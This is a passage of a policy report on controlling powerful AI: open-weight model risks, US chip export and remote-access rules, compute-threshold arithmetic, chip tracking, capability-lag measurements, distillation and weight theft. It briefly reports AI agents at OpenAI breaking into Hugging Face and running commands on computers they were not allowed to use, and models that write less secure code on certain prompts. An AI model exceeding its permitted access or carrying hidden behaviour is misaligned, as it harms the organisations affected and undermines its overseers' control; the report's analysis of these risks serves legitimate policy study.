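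Hosting companies have more practical control. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are too large for most people to run at home, so many users rent access from a cloud service. The service can install classifiers, keep records and ban accounts, as the developer of a closed model would. A government could require these measures of any service that offers the most capable open-weight models. This would restore many of the lost controls over ordinary customers, including criminals who don't want to buy their own hardware. It wouldn't affect people who already have the hardware or who use a host in another country.

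Platforms that distribute model files can protect the people who download them. Hugging Face uses a scanner called Guardian to look for hidden code and other technical threats, and it has helped find problems in thousands of models. But the scanner cannot detect what a downloader intends to do with a clean file.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. A bank can block a suspicious payment, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence. Security teams can fix software flaws before attackers use a model to find them. These defences also work against people who use no AI, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if a feared model turns out to be harmless.

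Open-weight models can strengthen cyber defenses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used an earlier version of GLM to secure its systems. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 as a tool for finding flaws and that he expected its low cost to help defenders.

Attackers benefit from the low cost too. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Large banks are among the organisations best able to pay for defence, so smaller organisations have reason to worry.

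Cyber defenders can patch a program quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes months. For biological risks, it therefore makes more sense to rely on filtering and on tests before publication, with outside defences as a backup.

### Monitor, open in tiers, or open by default?

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government watch for dangerous open-weight models and prepare to respond to them. NTIA also considered two alternatives, which were to restrict open weights or to leave them alone and perhaps promote them.

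NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the chapter that compares the three, lists several objections to restriction. Restriction would slow safety research and might drive talent abroad. Thresholds based on size would miss some of the worst harms, because people make sexual images of children with image models far smaller than any likely threshold. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts have held for source code. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

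Later events have supported the last objection. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the NTIA report, and his administration endorsed open models. CAISI continued the monitoring by testing both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But NTIA had also wanted the government to be able to respond to what it found. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after Z.ai had released the weights, and by then the government could only warn people.

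*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of openness in which a model becomes more open only after its developer shows that this is safe. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would set the thresholds and tests together. Most models could stay fully open. Models above a danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to researchers with checked credentials, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

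Weights can leak once approved researchers download them. Meta gave researchers this kind of access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. The closed environment avoids this problem because the weights never leave the host. The think tank also accepts that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

By contrast, AI Frontiers' commentary would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. That decision should depend on both the size of the estimated risk and how confident people are in the estimate. The commentary argues that rules on liability, licensing and exports look neutral but are harder on open developers, who can't control what others do with their models. It also argues that if open models must stay behind the frontier,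 every business and public agency will have to rent its best tools from a few companies.

By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Users of open weights can inspect a model before relying on it and keep private data on their own machines.

These benefits are real, and hosted models can't provide some of them. The argument about risk is weaker now. The commentary called the advantage that the best models gave to bad actors "negligible", but attackers have since used cheap open models in a marked rise in cyberattacks. However, Blanco reports that in early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. A month is a short time, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used, but the lack of a known attack still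 counts against predictions of immediate disaster.

The two camps agree on much of the procedure. The commentary accepts that frontier developers might have to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and record why they decided to publish. The Centre for Future Generations wants all of that too. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear, in which case a tiered system would keep the weights private and openness by default would release them.

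Whether to demand proof of safety or proof of danger should depend on the field. If an uncertain forecast about hacking turns out to be wrong, defenders can still patch programs and rebuild systems, at great expense. A mistake about pandemic viruses could kill millions of people before anyone corrected it. It is therefore reasonable to demand proof of safety for pandemic viruses and proof of danger in many other fields.

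Money also affects the debate. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who is more cautious. Both companies have a financial stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic loses customers to those models.

### The House report on Chinese models

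On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had investigated for seven months and examined three companies closely.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One of them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year.

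US companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen see a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace it. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where models come from, a list of the models inside a product (an "AI bill of materials"), and an American program to build open-weight alternatives.

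The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Replacing a model doesn't require work on cell towers, as replacing Huawei's equipment does. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. A downloaded copy also keeps working if its maker cuts off foreign customers, so the user loses only later versions.

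The concern about hidden behaviour is stronger. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Buyers can't test for this if they don't know which model a product uses, and the Cursor case shows that they often don't. The bill of materials therefore seems the most useful of the recommendations, and a procurement ban would be hard to enforce without it.

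A procurement ban protects the government and its contractors from a model's faults, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the model. An open-weight American model as capable as GLM-5.3 would free companies from depending on China, but it could add to criminal misuse because people could strip its safeguards in the same way. Congress was already considering a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any such program would need the tests and filters that developers can apply only before publication.

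### Weights published in another country

A government can set conditions for developers on its own territory, but the most capable open-weight models currently come from China. The United States had already put the Chinese developer Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The listing did not prevent Zhipu from building GLM-5.3, and it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the model.

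Some bills in Congress would make it a crime to download certain open models. Such a ban would deter companies like Airbnb, which are the easiest users to find and among the least dangerous, while criminals could get a copy from a site abroad. It would also face a First Amendment challenge. By October, Washington had chosen technical defences, limits on procurement and support for domestic competitors over a general ban (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

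The European Union has a somewhat wider reach, because its AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Foreign developers that want European business customers have a reason to comply, but those that only post their weights online and earn their money elsewhere have much less to lose by ignoring the Act.

National rules can therefore do a good deal about who uses foreign weights openly, including public agencies, large companies and the cloud services that host them, but very little about the published weights themselves. Only the government of the country where the developer is based can require tests before publication, and for GLM-5.3 that was China. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its motives may well be commercial or strategic, but a Chinese rule, unlike an American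 one, could delay the release of the next GLM.

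## What can controls on computing power do?

A government that can't require a foreign developer to test a model may still be able to limit how many chips the developer can get to train and run it.

### Why chips are easier to govern than models

A developer builds a model from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and send abroad. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing the chips instead.

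Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to hand them over. Officials can count chips and multiply by their speed to estimate what the owner could train. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

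Governments could use these properties to see who is building large models, to influence who gets chips, and to enforce rules. The paper lists a dozen possible measures, and its 19 authors disagreed about which of them, if any, would be wise.

| Tool | What it can enforce | Who runs it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Which chips a seller may ship, to whom and how many | US Commerce Department | In force; Congress is considering stricter ones |
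| Customer checks by data centres | Who may rent large amounts of compute | Data centres, under Commerce rules | In force since 19 November |
| Reporting above a compute threshold | Extra duties for developers of the largest models | European Union; US states | In force in the EU and California |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Nvidia; Commerce under a pending bill | Nvidia has announced a requirement for foreign cloud companies |
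| Limits built into hardware | How many chips can work together, or whether they run at all | Chip makers | Mostly proposals |

### Selling chips to China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because companies such as TSMC use American technology to produce them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

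Until January 2026 the bureau presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, doesn't because it has more than twice the H200's TPP. The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

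These conditions protect American supply much better than they limit what China could train. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to ship 500,000 to China. At 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, those chips together would need about six days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount at which California's law begins to apply to a model.

China has shown less interest in the H200 than this suggests. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said China was rejecting the chip, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

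The US government may also profit from the sales it restricts. The day before the January rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain chips with similar specifications, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips from Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so the government can apparently collect the duty on them. Officials who review licences then have a financial reason to approve them, whatever the security risk.

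Congress is close to taking away some of this discretion. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines already in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules. The machines may matter more than the chips in the long run, because a country that can make its own advanced chips no longer has to import them.

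On 9 December the House's final version of the annual defence bill included both bills and a third on tracking chips, and Congress was on course to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure.

### Renting chips in a third country

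Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't have imported, because export controls did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this gap came from a line of Commerce Department opinions, which had also weakened the government's case against Fable 5.

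The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

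Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in one data centre or in several that are linked. That is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of top speed, they would take almost a year to perform 9 × 10^24 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company can still rent enough compute for research or a modest model without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. This would work well for running many copies of a finished model but poorly for training one large model, because chips used in training have to exchange data constantly.

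Data centres have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A Chinese developer can easily pass this check by renting through a shell company with local owners. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on this exemption needs some idea of what its customer is running.

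Nvidia has also begun checking, by requiring cloud companies that rent out its chips to hand over customer lists before it allocates any. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays this from a report by The Information. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the US government sees a high risk of smuggling there. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission to install chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without a licence.

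That is still much narrower than the worldwide system the Biden administration designed in January 2025. That system would have left 18 allies almost unrestricted, capped chip sales to most other countries and banned sales to countries under arms embargoes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it, including its export controls on the weights of closed models.

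None of this catches a criminal who rents eight chips to run an open-weight model. A rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, which would at least have helped investigators trace such a person.

### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A regulator can't measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can estimate in advance how much compute the training will take:

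training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties. The model in the example is 10% below this threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations and put it above the threshold, though it would hardly be more dangerous.

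Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its training, a third of the EU's threshold.

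The threshold also covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability falls threefold each year:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Compared with the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Nearly three times as much |
| 1 | 9 × 10^24 | Just below |
| 2 | 3 × 10^24 | Less than a third |
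| 3 | 1 × 10^24 | A tenth |

If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). A regulator could lower a 10^25 threshold at the same rate, but after three years it would be 3.7 × 10^23, and the rules would cover many companies and laboratories far from the frontier. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules, partly to protect privacy.

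A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers should report and run tests, but a poor measure of danger. The thresholds of 10^26 operations in American state laws already seem too high for choosing those developers, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were reportedly trained with less computing power.

### Checking where a chip is

Export controls on chips do little if a buyer in Singapore can resell the chips to China unnoticed. The third bill in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company, and signals from the chip as the options.

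Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so nobody can make a chip in Shanghai pass for one in Singapore, 3,800 kilometres away, without extracting the chip's secret key.

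Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked, but its later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that non-US cloud companies specialising in AI chip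 rental would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software tracks chips using signal delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 of them (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

A smuggler won't keep the software running, so it is mainly useful for showing which chips have stopped reporting. Somebody then has to visit the data centre to find out whether those chips are broken, unplugged or gone. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it makes money from every chip it sells that reaches China through a reseller.

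### Limits inside the chip

Sastry and colleagues also describe several ways chip makers could restrict what a chip can do after it is sold. A maker could limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, leaving them useful for small jobs but not for training a frontier model. It could design chips that need regular permission over the network to keep working. Starting a very large training run could also require digital keys from several parties, such as the developer and a regulator.

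The United States has tried a crude version of the speed limit. To comply with the first US controls, Nvidia made a chip for China, the H800, with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them and adapted its software to the slow connections. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. A limit on connections raises the cost of training, but good engineers can offset part of the increase.

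Remote permission would be much harder to work around, but more dangerous. Someone who stole the keys could stop every hospital, bank and laboratory that used the chips. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the US government not to withhold permission in a trade dispute, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June gave them reason to doubt that. The Chip Security Act provides for tracking, and neither Faisal nor Newsroom America mentions remote permission. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that some ideas in the field still needed fundamental research.

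### Have the controls held China back?

Chips reach China despite the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped divert restricted technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

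Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If they were all as fast as an H200, 140,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, and 10,000 chips could do so in most of a year. The smuggled chips are unlikely to be in one place, so a single developer could use only some of them for training.

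Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier. GLM-5.3 scored as well on hacking tests as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, although its developer is on the US Entity List.

Opponents argue that the controls have failed because Chinese developers got chips anyway, by smuggling or renting, and the shortage pushed them to use compute more efficiently and to support Chinese chip makers. China's lack of interest in the H200 fits this view, since a country desperate for chips would have bought it. In 2025, seven Republican senators made a related argument against the Biden administration's rule, warning that it would drive other countries to cheap Chinese substitutes.

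Supporters of the controls think the same facts show that the policy works. Chinese companies wouldn't pay smugglers or rent servers in Malaysia if they could get enough chips at home. They have talented engineers and plenty of money, so without the controls they might have caught up completely. The Chinese government may have refused the H200 to protect its own chip industry, even if that hurt its AI developers.

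The evidence doesn't settle how well the controls work, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted access to chips. Their progress also owes something to distillation from American models. The evidence does rule out the strongest claim for the controls, that they can keep a determined country from building a model near the frontier. More plausibly, they make such models slower and more expensive to build and limit how many copies Chinese companies can run. Figures on how much compute those companies have for experiments and for serving customers would be more informative than benchmark scores, because a shortage would show up in those figures first.

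### What a count of chips or operations misses

Export controls also can't remove chips that a country already has. A data centre chip works for years, so a new restriction mainly affects how fast the country's stock grows.

As used above, the formula for training compute covers only pretraining, but much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes of OpenAI's o3. A regulator could add that stage to the count, but not the compute used later, when users have a model reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. However, one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

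Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have to process 45 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. The compute used to run models makes training thresholds less effective but strengthens the case for controlling chips, because someone who steals or downloads a frontier model still needs a great many chips to run thousands of copies of it as agents.

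The link between compute and ability may be changing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) use OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. This means perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. If better algorithms caused the change, a fixed threshold will become outdated much faster than the threefold rate in the table implies.

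The forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the drop is partly a delayed effect of more chips and should slow down again. The steep part of the trend covers only a few months of one company's models, all tested on that company's own code. It is too early to rewrite the thresholds, but the trend is a good reason for regulators to review them every year.

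### What inspectors could verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code to check part of this. If a data centre held 10,000 H200s, they could calculate the most it could do in 90 days at 40% of top speed:

10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the speed but still keep it below the limit. Visits, electricity use and signals from the chips could confirm that the number of chips hadn't changed.

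Undeclared chips are the harder problem. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, which could work because so few factories make them. Inspectors would compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number each country declared. The match would have to be very close. If the factories had made a million H200s and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to break the agreement. China would also have to open its chip factories to inspection, and the United States would have to reveal where its companies keep their most valuable equipment.

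If a data centre has enough chips to exceed the limit, inspectors can't tell by counting them whether the chips are training one large model or serving millions of customers. Inspectors would then need records of what the chips were doing, in a form that didn't expose trade secrets or private conversations. Sastry and colleagues propose research on this kind of monitoring.

Counting chips can verify a limit on compute, but not a limit on ability like the one OpenAI proposed in November. If efficiency tripled every year, two countries that wanted to hold ability constant would have to cut the permitted compute by two-thirds each year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of hidden chips.

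## How long does a restriction last before others catch up?

Chip controls may slow a rival down, but restricting a particular model protects people only until somebody offers an equally capable one without the restriction. This delay, called the capability lag, can be zero. For example, weaker models could find the same flaws that set off the June dispute over Fable 5, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that ability from anyone.

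A rival can develop an equally capable model independently, train a copy on the restricted model's answers, or steal its weights. Independent development can be very fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has observed. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so it helped criminals less than an unprotected model would have.

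Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think GLM-5.3 is an unprotected model comparable to Anthropic's restricted one. Z.ai released its weights around the end of August, a little under five months after Project Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months. By their account, it took only one rival to make such a model available without protections, about three months after that forecast.

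### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test favours open models, because one counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. If it has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

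CAISI compares countries. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the scale CAISI used for this estimate, every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

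UK AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to measure how far GLM-5.2, from June 2026, lagged in hacking. One of the network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and Barry later measured GLM-5.3.

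| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
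| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models is mostly the same as comparing Chinese with American ones. The choice of tests has a larger effect on the measured gap. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of those tests aren't public.

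*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot AI and finds that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. A week later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. NIST reports that it never managed to use a flaw to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

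Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, which tends to make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI adds that closed companies don't always release their best models, which can have the same effect. Other problems make the lag look longer. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, but an attacker might. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make some 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger.

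The lag in one skill can also be much shorter than the average lag. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and verifying software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The House Homeland Security Committee says people can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That seems right for finding flaws but too strong for hacking as a whole. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, though this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

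Past lags are also a poor guide when a model makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. Rivals on the old trend would have needed those seven months on top of their usual lag, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's exploit count in Anthropic's tests within five months.

These lags apply to models that need a server full of expensive chips. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card are more relevant for anyone worried about amateurs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag behind the frontier at up to a year, based on data from 2025.

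### Copying a model through its answers

Companies often use distillation to make small versions of their own large models. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could produce as many, so a provider has to detect the accounts as a group. The House committee says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had harvested answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

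It's much less clear how far copying shortens the lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. GLM-5.2 came out about eight weeks after GPT-5.5, so any copying would have been quick. But CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with the older GPT-5.2, so any copying left it well short of GPT-5.5.

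The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits, possibly because a copier can learn only from answers the provider's safeguards let through. But GLM-5.1, allegedly a copy of Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 when the security blog dualuse tested them on private scenarios built from real vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A pure copy would be unlikely to beat the original, so Z.ai probably added something of its own, and preventing the copying probably would not have kept it from building a model with these skills.

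Providers ban suspicious accounts, share information about them and hide most of a model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. When a request to Fable 5 looks like an attempt to copy the model, Anthropic also reroutes it. These measures inconvenience honest researchers who need many answers for their work. Limiting access to a few hundred vetted organisations is a stronger defence because outsiders can't query the model at all, but it ends when the model is released publicly.

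### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole a restricted model would catch up immediately and would have it without its classifiers, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. A state intelligence service is the most likely to succeed and has little reason to share what it steals, so the restriction might well still work against everyone else. But a criminal or an angry employee could post the model's weights online, which would end the restriction permanently.

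RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach the top level without government help. A developer can't lock the weights away, because engineers need to work on the model and it has to run in many data centres to serve customers.

Large model files are harder to steal over a network. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so if a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief would need about 140 days to copy them. Anthropic introduced limits like this in May 2025. They don't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, and they work only if internal barriers hold. At OpenAI in July, five AI agents ran commands on research computers they weren't supposed to use. That doesn't mean they could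 have taken any weights, but future security plans will have to guard against a company's own models as well as outsiders.

### What a head start is worth

UK AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have the best closed models. A simple model shows how much they could do with it. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every h months, and the lag is L months. By the time attackers catch up, the defenders have fixed

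1 − 0.5^(L/h)

of the original weaknesses.

| Lag (L) | Half fixed every 3 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 21% | 11% |
| 6 months | 75% | 29% | 16% |
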